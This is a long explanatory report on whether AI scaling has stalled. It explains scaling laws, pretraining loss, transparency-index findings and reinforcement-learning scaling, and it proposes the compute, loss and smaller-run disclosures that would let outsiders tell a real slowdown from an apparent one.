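# Disclosure requirements that could make AI scaling evidence verifiable

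## What are people arguing about when they say AI scaling has stalled?

Scaling means improving an AI model by training it with more computing power and more data. It has driven much of the recent progress in language models, the programs behind chatbots. Since late 2024, researchers, journalists and companies have disagreed about whether scaling still improves models as much as it used to. A handful of companies hold the figures that would settle the question, and they publish few of them. Disclosure requirements are rules that would make these companies report the figures to the public or to a government body.

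### Tokens, loss and the scaling law

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. In pretraining, usually the longest stage of training, the model works through a very large body of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. All later training is called post-training, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure makes whatever led to success more likely. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining and post-training together, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

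Developers track pretraining by measuring the loss, which is the average of −ln *p* over a long text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a 50 per cent chance contributes 0.69, one to which it gave 10 per cent contributes 2.30, and one it was certain of contributes zero, so lower is better. Researchers measure loss on held-out text, meaning text kept out of training, because a model can memorise its training text and score well on it without having learned anything general. Some authors call the same quantity "cross-entropy" or "log-perplexity". Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so a loss of 0.99 gives a perplexity of about 2.7, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

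A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the size of the training effort. In its simplest form, with *C* for training compute, it reads

L(C) = floor + A·C^(−a)

The floor is the part of the loss that training cannot remove, because text is not fully predictable. The rest, A·C^(−a), is the reducible loss. *A* sets its size, and the small positive exponent *a* sets how fast it shrinks. The formula assumes that data and model size grow in suitable proportion to compute. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, an essay on AI regulation, Caputo (2025) notes that pushing one input far past the best ratio brings only moderate gains.

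In an invented example with rounded figures, the floor is 0.5, the reducible loss at the starting compute is also 0.5, and *a* is 0.1.

| Compute, relative to start | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | – |
| 10 | 0.397 | 0.897 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 0.315 | 0.815 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 0.251 | 0.751 | 0.065 |
| 10,000 | 0.199 | 0.699 | 0.052 |

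Every tenfold increase in compute removes about 21 per cent of the remaining reducible loss. Because less loss remains each time, the absolute gain halves over four steps, while each step needs ten times as much compute as the one before. The table shows the scaling law working exactly as fitted, so someone who complains of diminishing returns and someone who insists that the law is intact may be describing the same curve.

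### Three claims that sound alike

People who say scaling has stalled may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

(a) *Loss falls more slowly than the fitted scaling law predicts.* A developer fits the law to a series of small training runs, uses it to forecast the loss of a large run, and then gets a higher loss than forecast. Testing this requires comparing the forecast with the result for both compute and loss.

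(b) *Loss falls as predicted but yields less capability.* Customers pay for finished tasks, and the link between loss and task performance is empirical. Caputo judges the correlation reasonably good across a range of economically valuable tasks, but notes that models sometimes have abilities that nobody forecast. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) fits a power law directly from the training budget to the logarithm of accuracy, without using loss. The fit was accurate on several popular benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed fixed, even though scaling laws are commonly thought unable to predict task performance reliably. If this result holds for the largest models, claim (b) becomes testable too. It would be true where loss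 matches its forecast but accuracy falls below its forecast.

(c) *Money, chips, power or data run short, so developers stop scaling although the law still holds.* Caputo cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, twenty times the roughly 15 trillion used to train leading models as of early 2025. He also expects compute and energy to limit scaling within years unless there is a breakthrough.

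A shortage of good text can produce either (a) or (c), depending on how the developer responds. If it keeps adding compute without enough data, the loss ends up higher than forecast. If it decides that the next run isn't worth the money, the curve gets no new point. In both cases, an outsider who knows neither the compute nor the loss sees a new model that is not much better than the old one.

The distinction also matters for law. Caputo mainly worries that nearly every rule for the most capable models depends on a scale threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act. If more pretraining stops producing gains but capability keeps rising by other means, those thresholds will pick out the wrong models.

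### The dispute since November 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the largest training runs had disappointed the companies behind them. According to Caputo's summary, the coverage named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and some eminent researchers, including long-standing advocates of scaling, predicted the end of the pretraining era because the supply of text was limited. The developers denied the reports. Even if the reports were accurate, disappointment with a model is a judgement about capability relative to cost. A company could be disappointed because the loss was higher than forecast, because the loss matched the forecast but brought little added capability, or because its expectations were inflated.

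General measures of capability kept climbing afterwards. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026), the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, rose from 60 to nearly 100 per cent in a year. Another common measure is the task horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, by then no longer the company's newest model. It also reports that the horizon doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private.

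The argument was still unsettled on 10 November 2026, when Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, summarised the latest edition of Stanford University's long-running AI study as finding that scaling is hitting limits, which could refer to any of the three claims. Twelve days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's losses for its base models (models after pretraining and before post-training) and proposed that all developers adopt the measure. This was the first substantial release of loss figures from a leading closed developer. On OpenAI's main test text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the newest models score below 0.8. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the text is a held-out snapshot of the company's own code, so the figures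 measure how well the models predict code and perhaps little else.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the release as confirmation that pre-training is still improving. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, saw "remarkable acceleration over the past year or so". The fall in loss counts against the crudest version of the stall claim, that loss has stopped improving.

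OpenAI's chart does not test claim (a), because it plots loss against the date of each model's release or evaluation and leaves out the compute. Under the invented law from the table, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 (the level at which, by Pachocki's account, OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems) would need about 95 times the compute. If OpenAI used 30 times as much, its loss fell faster than the law predicts, and if it used a thousand times as much, its loss fell more slowly. With an assumed floor of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the same fall would need roughly 750 times the compute. Nobody outside the company can say whether its loss fell faster or slower than predicted. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute. A test of the scaling law has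 to separate those two causes, since better research changes the formula and more compute changes an input to it. The same remark is mild evidence against claim (c), at least at OpenAI, because the company has evidently not stopped spending.

### Why rising benchmark scores do not settle claim (a)

People who dispute that AI has stalled usually cite benchmark scores, which combine the effects of pretraining, post-training and the reasoning a model does before it answers. OpenAI's own figures show how far progress in pretraining can diverge from overall progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that pretraining loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Someone who watched only benchmarks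 in those years would have inferred that pretraining was healthy, while the loss alone would have suggested a stall in AI.

Neither inference supports a conclusion about the scaling law. The law predicts a flat stretch in the loss if the developer did not raise its compute much, and claim (a) predicts one if it did. There is also some doubt about the stretch itself, as thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. He thinks this unlikely but possible, and OpenAI concedes that its held-out sample is small.

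A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so it stops registering improvement near that ceiling, even if the loss keeps falling. Scores can also rise because the training data included the test questions or similar ones. And a small change in loss may accompany a large change in what a model can do. Pachocki describes abilities that appeared at particular levels of loss, such as productive step-by-step reasoning at GPT-4's 0.91, and stresses that nobody could have predicted them from the loss. He presents this as a reason to track the loss. It is weaker as evidence against claim (b) because, as thezvi objects, everything about these models was improving together, and a correlation across a few successive models cannot separate the effect of pretraining from the rest.

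### What the public record lacks

To test claim (a), an outsider needs the compute and loss of several models that the developer trained in a comparable way and measured on the same held-out text, precisely enough to distinguish a bend in the curve from noise. Testing claim (b) requires capability results for the same models, and testing claim (c) requires the amounts of data and compute that developers have used and could still obtain. OpenAI has now published one column of a table of these numbers, and Microsoft has added one entry, a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text. At the end of November 2026, thezvi was still urging Anthropic and Google to follow.

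Frontier developers have largely stopped publishing loss curves in their technical reports, and they normally treat them as trade secrets. Sometimes they publish no report at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released none for Llama 4.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have run since 2023, is the most systematic survey of what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated as current in October 2026. This edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources used to build a model ("upstream"), 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use. The team approached 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these submitted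 their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two team members scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. Companies could then contest their scores, which raised the average by almost ten points.

The final average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Part of the drop from 2024 is probably due to the questions, since the team made many of them stricter and kept only nine of the hundred unchanged. But companies' behaviour also changed. According to Stanford CRFM's project summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of companies agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent a year earlier. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its 2024 model but no compute figure in 2025.

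Compute and data fall in the upstream group of indicators, which had the lowest scores. Nine of the 34 upstream indicators cover compute, including the amount used for the final training run, the amount with experiments included, the hardware and the energy. Twenty cover data, including its size and composition. The average company satisfied 9.2 upstream indicators and the median company six. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied at most three, and Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none. The only upstream fact that a clear majority disclosed was the name of the compute provider (9 of 13 companies). Wan and colleagues list training data and training compute among the most opaque topics in the index, and they found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its evaluations. According to Stanford CRFM, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored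 zero on basic model information, which includes model size.

Even these low scores overstate how much companies disclose that is relevant to the scaling dispute. The index sometimes gives credit to a developer that says it lacks a figure and names the supplier who has it, so a company can earn credit without disclosing a number. The index covers one flagship model per company, which provides at most one data point on a scaling curve. None of its hundred indicators concerns loss on held-out text, so a company could score 100 without publishing that figure.

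## Which facts about a training run would tell a real slowdown from an apparent one?

Claim (a) is that loss falls more slowly than the fitted scaling law predicts. An outsider can call the gap between predicted and measured loss a slowdown only if it is larger than the errors in both numbers and if nothing except the scale of training changed between the runs. A developer would therefore have to disclose enough information, precisely enough, for outsiders to check both conditions.

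### A law with two inputs

A developer can spend compute on a larger model or on more text, and the one-variable law hides that choice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a law that keeps the two inputs apart:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7

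*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the floor. The term with *N* is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the term with *D* is the loss due to limited training text. To test their results, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a run of that size, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The constants reflect that team's text, tokens and training method, so they will differ for other developers' models.

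Training takes about 6*ND* operations, because each parameter needs roughly two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and four more when the training procedure corrects it. Every compute budget therefore has a best split between *N* and *D*. As the budget grows, the best split keeps the two reducible terms in a fixed ratio, so both shrink by the same factor. If *N* grows as C^x, then *D* grows as C^(1−x), and equal shrinkage requires 0.34x = 0.28(1 − x), which gives x ≈ 0.45. Each term then falls as C^(−0.34 × 0.45), or roughly C^(−0.15). Since 10^(−0.15) is about 0.71, tenfold compute removes about 29 per cent of the reducible loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the general exponent as αβ/(α + β), where α and β are the exponents on *N* and *D*.

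Later researchers have criticised both the constants and the form of the law. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered about 240 of the runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They got a loss floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, which would make reducible loss proportional to compute to the power −0.18. The original team later confirmed that its fitting software had stopped before reaching the best values. Printing the data exponent as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 also inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic bias in another of the original team's methods, which fits a parabola to runs of equal compute.

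These corrections matter to the dispute over whether scaling has stalled. Suppose a developer starts at Chinchilla's size and raises parameters and tokens by a factor of 3.2 each, for ten times the compute. The constants printed by Hoffmann and colleagues predict that the loss will fall by 0.072, while those of Besiroglu and colleagues predict a fall of 0.053. A measured fall of 0.053 would be well short of the first forecast but match the second, although both forecasts derive from the same experiments. Published constants therefore can't replace the developer's own.

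The floor is itself hard to estimate. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) argue that model size and data interact, whereas the 2022 formula adds their effects. They added one exponent to couple the two, which improved most predictions on one large set of runs and lowered the estimated floor from 0.45 to 0.03. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how it splits between the floor and the reducible part. They therefore don't conclude that text is almost perfectly predictable. Because reducible loss can't be measured directly, an outsider needs the total loss of several runs, and a company's own statement of how much reducible loss remains would not replace them.

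### How much rounding the evidence survives

If we accept the exponent of −0.15, we can easily calculate how an error in reported compute affects the forecast.

| How the developer reports compute | Largest error in compute | Shift in predicted reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two significant figures | 5% | under 1% |
| Accurate to within 30% | 30% | about 4% |
| One significant figure | 50% | about 6% |
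| Nearest power of ten | 3.2 times too high or too low | up to 16% down or 19% up |
| "Above 10^25 FLOP" | no limit | no limit |

Because the exponent is small, the errors are small, but so is the effect of a real slowdown. If the exponent halved to 0.075 for the last tenfold increase in compute, reducible loss would fall by 16 per cent instead of 29 and end up 19 per cent above the forecast. Rounding a single compute figure to the nearest power of ten can produce an error of the same size. If both figures are rounded, runs reported as 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP could be almost equal in compute or almost a hundredfold apart, and the law would predict anything from no improvement to a halving of reducible loss. Neither order-of-magnitude figures nor a bare statement that a run crossed a threshold can therefore reveal a slowdown of this size.

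One significant figure would be enough to detect a halved exponent, but not a milder slowdown. If the exponent dropped only to 0.12, the gap would be about 7 per cent, and an error of 4 to 6 per cent would obscure most of it, so two significant figures are a sensible minimum.

An error that multiplies every run's figure by the same factor does much less harm, because the fit absorbs it into the constant *A*. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the model sizes printed in the 2022 Chinchilla paper disagree with a standard formula for all 50 models, by up to 15.2 per cent, and that this barely changes the fitted law. When they multiplied every size by the same number, the exponent hardly changed. When they added the same number of parameters to every model, as a different way of counting would, the exponent ranged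 from 0.20 to 0.48. Such differences in counting have already caused confusion. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, note that the two best-known scaling studies counted parameters and compute differently. A developer should therefore apply one counting rule to all its runs and state it. Choosing a rule that would make two developers' figures comparable is a separate problem.

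Loss needs to be reported to more decimal places than one might expect. In the example above, the larger model has a reducible loss of about 0.175. Rounding total loss to two decimals can introduce an error of 0.005, or 3 per cent of the reducible loss. Rounding to one decimal can introduce an error of 29 per cent, as much as the whole gain from tenfold compute.

The forecast also has error. Videau and colleagues held back the 112 runs in one data set that used the most compute and predicted their losses from the other runs. A power law fitted separately to each ratio of tokens to parameters missed by 1.0 per cent of total loss on average, the 2022 formula by 2.3 per cent and their own formula by 0.6 per cent. Most of the total loss cannot be reduced, so these errors are much larger as a share of the loss that can. At a total loss of 1.86, an error of 1 per cent is 11 per cent of the reducible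 loss, and an error of 2.3 per cent is about 25 per cent, which would completely hide a halving of the exponent. The forecast is probably less reliable than the compute figure, provided that the developer reports compute to two significant figures. It can improve only if the developer discloses the runs behind it.

### Four other causes of a disappointing loss

Precise figures for two models can still mislead. In an invented example, a developer trains a model of Chinchilla's size, then announces a successor trained with ten times the compute. The 2022 formula describes the developer's models exactly. It predicts that the loss will fall from 1.94 to 1.86, but the successor's loss is 1.89. The public would see the same announcement in every case in the table below.

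| What happened | Parameters | Tokens | Loss at the old scale with the new recipe | Successor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real slowdown | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.89 |
| Model too large for its data | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.89 |
| Changed data mix | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.97 | 1.89 |
| Run stopped half-way | 221 billion | 2.2 trillion of a planned 4.4 | 1.94 | 1.89 |

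The developer with the oversized model found no new text and put all the extra compute into parameters. Whether that counts as a slowdown depends partly on how the word is defined. Its returns fell, but the two-variable law predicted the fall, and more text would reverse it. Something similar happened across the field. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, developers trained most large models of 2020 to 2022 on about 300 billion tokens, even as parameter counts rose from 175 billion to 530 billion. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, but scored 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0 on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions. By the formula, Gopher's poor balance of parameters and text raised its reducible loss as much as a fourfold cut in compute would have. Anyone who plotted the models of that period against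 compute alone would have underestimated how much compute could improve performance.

A new mix of training text can raise the loss on a fixed test text at every scale. In the invented example, the developer added text less like the test text, and a run at the old scale with the new mix would have scored 1.97. From that baseline, tenfold compute removes the usual 29 per cent of reducible loss. The effect of the mix can be large in practice. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues point out in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that, for Gopher's compute budget, the 2022 study put the best model size at 40 billion parameters with one text collection and 73 billion with another. The 2022 study used different fitting methods for the two estimates, so the text may not explain the whole difference.

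The slope can also depend on the test text. For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), Held, Hall and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three text collections, with the same configuration. For models trained on one collection, a hundredfold increase in compute cut the loss from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and mathematics questions, and from 3.16 to an expected 1.61 on humanities questions. A developer that reported only the science and mathematics results would show lower returns than one that reported only the humanities results, even if their models were identical.

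Some runs also fail partially because hardware breaks, the loss spikes and does not fully recover, or managers stop the run early. If the successor was trained on only half its planned tokens but the company published the planned compute, the formula would again give 1.89. The actual token count and the loss curve within the run would both reveal the shortfall.

A better training method can make the next generation look like a slowdown. Suppose a successor gets ten times the compute plus a new training method worth another threefold, and the model after that gets only another tenfold increase in compute. Reducible loss falls by 40 per cent and then by 29 per cent. An observer who took 40 per cent for the normal return on compute would report a slowdown where there was none. A better method can also hide a real slowdown. In the invented example, a method worth 2.6 times the compute would have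 done so by lowering the successor's loss from 1.89 to 1.86.

### Smaller runs with the same recipe

The one-variable law has three unknowns: the floor, the size of the reducible loss and the exponent. Two published models are too few to determine them, so they cannot show a bend in the curve, however precise their figures. Three smaller runs are just enough to determine the law, and a fourth makes it possible to check whether the law fits. If the developer trains all of them with the same data mix, algorithm and proportions as the large run, differences in those factors cannot explain a gap between the large run's result and the law's prediction.

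The burden would be modest, because runs at a thousandth, a hundredth, a thirtieth and a tenth of the final compute would together use only about 14 per cent as much compute as the final run. Developers probably have similar runs already, since according to Videau and colleagues frontier laboratories project their largest runs almost exclusively from power laws fitted to a single recipe. One more small run with the previous model's recipe would show how much of a new model's gain came from the change in recipe.

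Smaller runs help only if they are close enough in size to the large one. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that the 2022 formula matched the original runs well when fitted to all of them. When they fitted it only to the smaller runs and predicted runs with up to 50 times more compute, accuracy fell as the gap widened. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and used it for models 2 to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8 per cent of total loss, which the paper counts as clean transfer. That may be accurate enough for planning, but the error is larger than the effect of tenfold compute in the invented example, which changes total loss by less than 4 per cent. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in their runs and warned that very small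 models lead to different projections than larger ones. A bend between tiny runs and a huge one may therefore reflect existing curvature rather than a new slowdown.

Poorly tuned small runs can make scaling appear to slow down when it hasn't. Developers must choose settings for every training run, such as how much to adjust the parameters at each step, and Lourie and colleagues found that small models are far more sensitive to these settings than large ones. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw one, but it extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. A developer that tuned too little would record losses that are too high, mostly for its smallest models. The fitted curve would then be too steep and predict too low a loss for the large run, so a healthy large run would look disappointing. Developers should therefore report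 how many combinations they tried alongside each small run's loss.

### A forecast recorded before the run

Once the large run's loss is known, either side of the dispute can choose the small runs, the formula and the floor that support its view. Two formulas can fit the same runs well but differ in accuracy on more distant ones. In tests by Videau and colleagues, the 2022 formula and their own each explained over 99 per cent of the variation in the middle range of one data set. On that data set's most distant runs, the 2022 formula had an average error of 5.2 per cent and theirs had an average error of 0.7 per cent.

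A dated forecast removes that freedom. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues predicted from small runs that Gopher's compute would be better used to train a much smaller model on more text, and only then trained Chinchilla. They acknowledged that they still had only two comparable runs at large scale.

The closest proposal to a duty of this kind comes from safety policy. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, considers what companies should tell the public or their governments before a large run, under commitments that sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. His list includes the expected compute, the start and end dates, a description of the data and the expected capability. He argues that scaling laws link these items, so a mismatch should prompt questions, and that outsiders can later compare the plans with what the company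 did. Belfield concedes that companies may regard the expected compute and dates as commercially sensitive, and suggests giving the most sensitive details only to trusted bodies such as home governments. His list omits expected loss, but adding it would take little extra work, because a company that plans a run by scaling law has to calculate it anyway.

A cautious developer could forecast a high loss to be sure of beating it. Outsiders can check for this by fitting the smaller runs and computing their own forecast. A forecast also needs an error range, because a miss smaller than the scaling law's usual error isn't evidence of a slowdown. Even a clear miss by one model could be bad luck in that run. Two successive misses in the same direction, with the recipe held fixed, would be much harder to attribute to luck. The final disclosure set should specify a reporting schedule that would produce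 such a sequence.

### The quantities an outsider needs

1. **Parameters.** The total number, and also the number used for each token if only part of the model works on each one.
2. **Tokens.** The number the model actually processed in pretraining, with the share that was repeated text.
3. **Compute by stage.** The FLOP actually used for pretraining, separate from post-training and from abandoned runs, to two significant figures and with one counting rule for every run.
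4. **Loss on a fixed held-out text.** Three decimal places, on the same text for every model and every smaller run, plus the loss curve within the large run. Which text to use is a question of its own.
5. **Smaller runs.** At least four with the large run's recipe, the largest at about a tenth of its compute, each with its parameters, tokens, compute, loss and number of settings tried.
6. **A prior prediction.** The expected loss and its error range, the planned compute and the formula used, all dated before the large run starts.
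7. **Changes of recipe.** What changed in the data mix, model design and training method since the last reported model, any interruption or early stop, and one small run with the old recipe for comparison.

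## Does pretraining loss still matter when gains also come from later training?

The quantities listed so far describe pretraining, and critics of loss-based disclosure object that much recent progress came later. Developers measure loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins, so the published loss doesn't reflect that training. It also doesn't change when users let the released model reason for longer or connect it to tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, can lower the loss when used in pretraining, but the loss curve omits the compute that produced the data. Synthetic data used in post-training doesn't affect the curve. A major example behind the objection is the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

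### Rules that depend on pretraining scale

According to Caputo, pretraining helped regulators because a large run needs scarce chips and energy, which a government can track, and because scaling laws let officials roughly forecast what the run will produce. Only a few rich companies could afford such runs, so the rules could exempt everyone else. He then describes a "pretraining frontier", a ceiling on the capability that developers can reach by scaling pretraining alone. If there is such a ceiling, more companies will reach it as chips get cheaper, and they will try different ways to get past it. Compute thresholds would then start to miss the models they were written to cover.

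Caputo himself replies that new sources of data could lift the ceiling. He adds that companies like scaling because it makes returns predictable, so they will look for new forms of it, and that reasoning models already produce better answers by using more compute when they run. He suggests counting all the compute used to develop and run a model, and he treats transparency as the first requirement of good regulation.

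Later evidence has weakened his premise but strengthened part of his worry. In early 2025 he could point to several years in which the best models clustered around GPT-4's level, but OpenAI's loss has since fallen well below GPT-4's, so gains from pretraining had not ended. But Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claims that a rebuilt pretraining method matches the capability of the company's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. A fixed FLOP threshold does not account for such gains, whereas loss on a fixed text should fall as a result of them.

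Caputo's argument is also about which models a law should cover, whereas a loss figure helps readers interpret benchmark gains. They can compare it with benchmark scores to see whether the gains came with better pretraining.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Until GPT-5, OpenAI had increased training compute around a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. But it very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the inputs to AI models.

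Epoch AI attributes this to the relative cost of improving a model at each stage. Until recently, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling post-training spending would raise the total cost by 2 per cent, while tripling pretraining spending would nearly triple it. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance, though it warns that this figure is rough and varies by benchmark.

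The comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI probably used more total compute, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected the dip to be brief and forecast that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Its reasoning was that developers can't keep multiplying a small part of their compute budget for long before it becomes a large part.

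In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted benchmark performance against pretraining compute for eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of one another, and extrapolated to GPT-4.5, whose scores were on or above the trend. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and saw this as "a big disaster". Both accounts can be right, because pretraining may have delivered what the trend predicted while a rival got more useful results for less money. That is closest to claim (c), except that developers held back because they had found a cheaper way to improve, not because anything had run out. The evidence is thin, however, because the trend was fitted to one family of models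 from one company and uses benchmark scores instead of losses.

### The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has given one of the few usable figures for reinforcement-learning compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model, or 3.75 per cent of the pretraining compute. The paper could give only ratios for other companies. OpenAI raised reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

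Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, cites a chart from the Grok 4 launch suggesting that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. In November 2025, he thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that point but had not reached it. If the chart is accurate, reinforcement learning, which a pretraining loss curve does not cover, went from about 1 per cent of pretraining compute to rough parity at one company in about a year.

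### Curves for reinforcement learning

Researchers have tried to give this stage its own scaling law. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

*C* is reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ is the initial pass rate, *A* is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. In an invented example, R₀ is 0.20, *A* is 0.60, *B* is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 chip-hours. The pass rate is 0.40 at 10,000 chip-hours, 0.47 at 20,000, 0.52 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 80,000.

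Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model and fitted the formula to the first 50,000 chip-hours. Its forecast up to 100,000 chip-hours closely matched the measured pass rates. But the ceiling, *A*, depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, storing the last layer's numbers more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones.

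Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a straight-line law, in which each doubling of compute always adds the same number of points. They fitted both to the first 200 training steps of two runs, and both explained over 99 per cent of the variation on average. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. A model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code bent towards a plateau. Forecasts worked well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. Meta also reports straight-line growth for *Muse Spark*, but over a range in which the two laws may look alike.

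Someone who suspects that returns to reinforcement learning are falling has no agreed forecast to check the results against. The two laws disagree about whether a ceiling exists, and tests on language models extend them to only about twice the compute they were fitted on, while frontier developers have been increasing compute tenfold at a time. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning in general, tested forecasts at ten to a hundred times the fitted compute and argues that no scaling law holds for arbitrary tasks.

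### Is reinforcement learning an inefficient way to scale?

Ord's case rests mainly on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, against compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer, raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At half the slope, raising accuracy from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this: accuracy rose from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase.

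He then compares both with pretraining. Earlier studies estimated that a thousandfold increase in inference is worth a hundredfold increase in training compute, or about one GPT generation. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so the same gain would take a millionfold increase. Developers could afford the early increases because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. Going from 1 to 10 per cent of pretraining compute adds less than a tenth to the total training cost. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he allows for perhaps one tenfold increase before that point and another after it.

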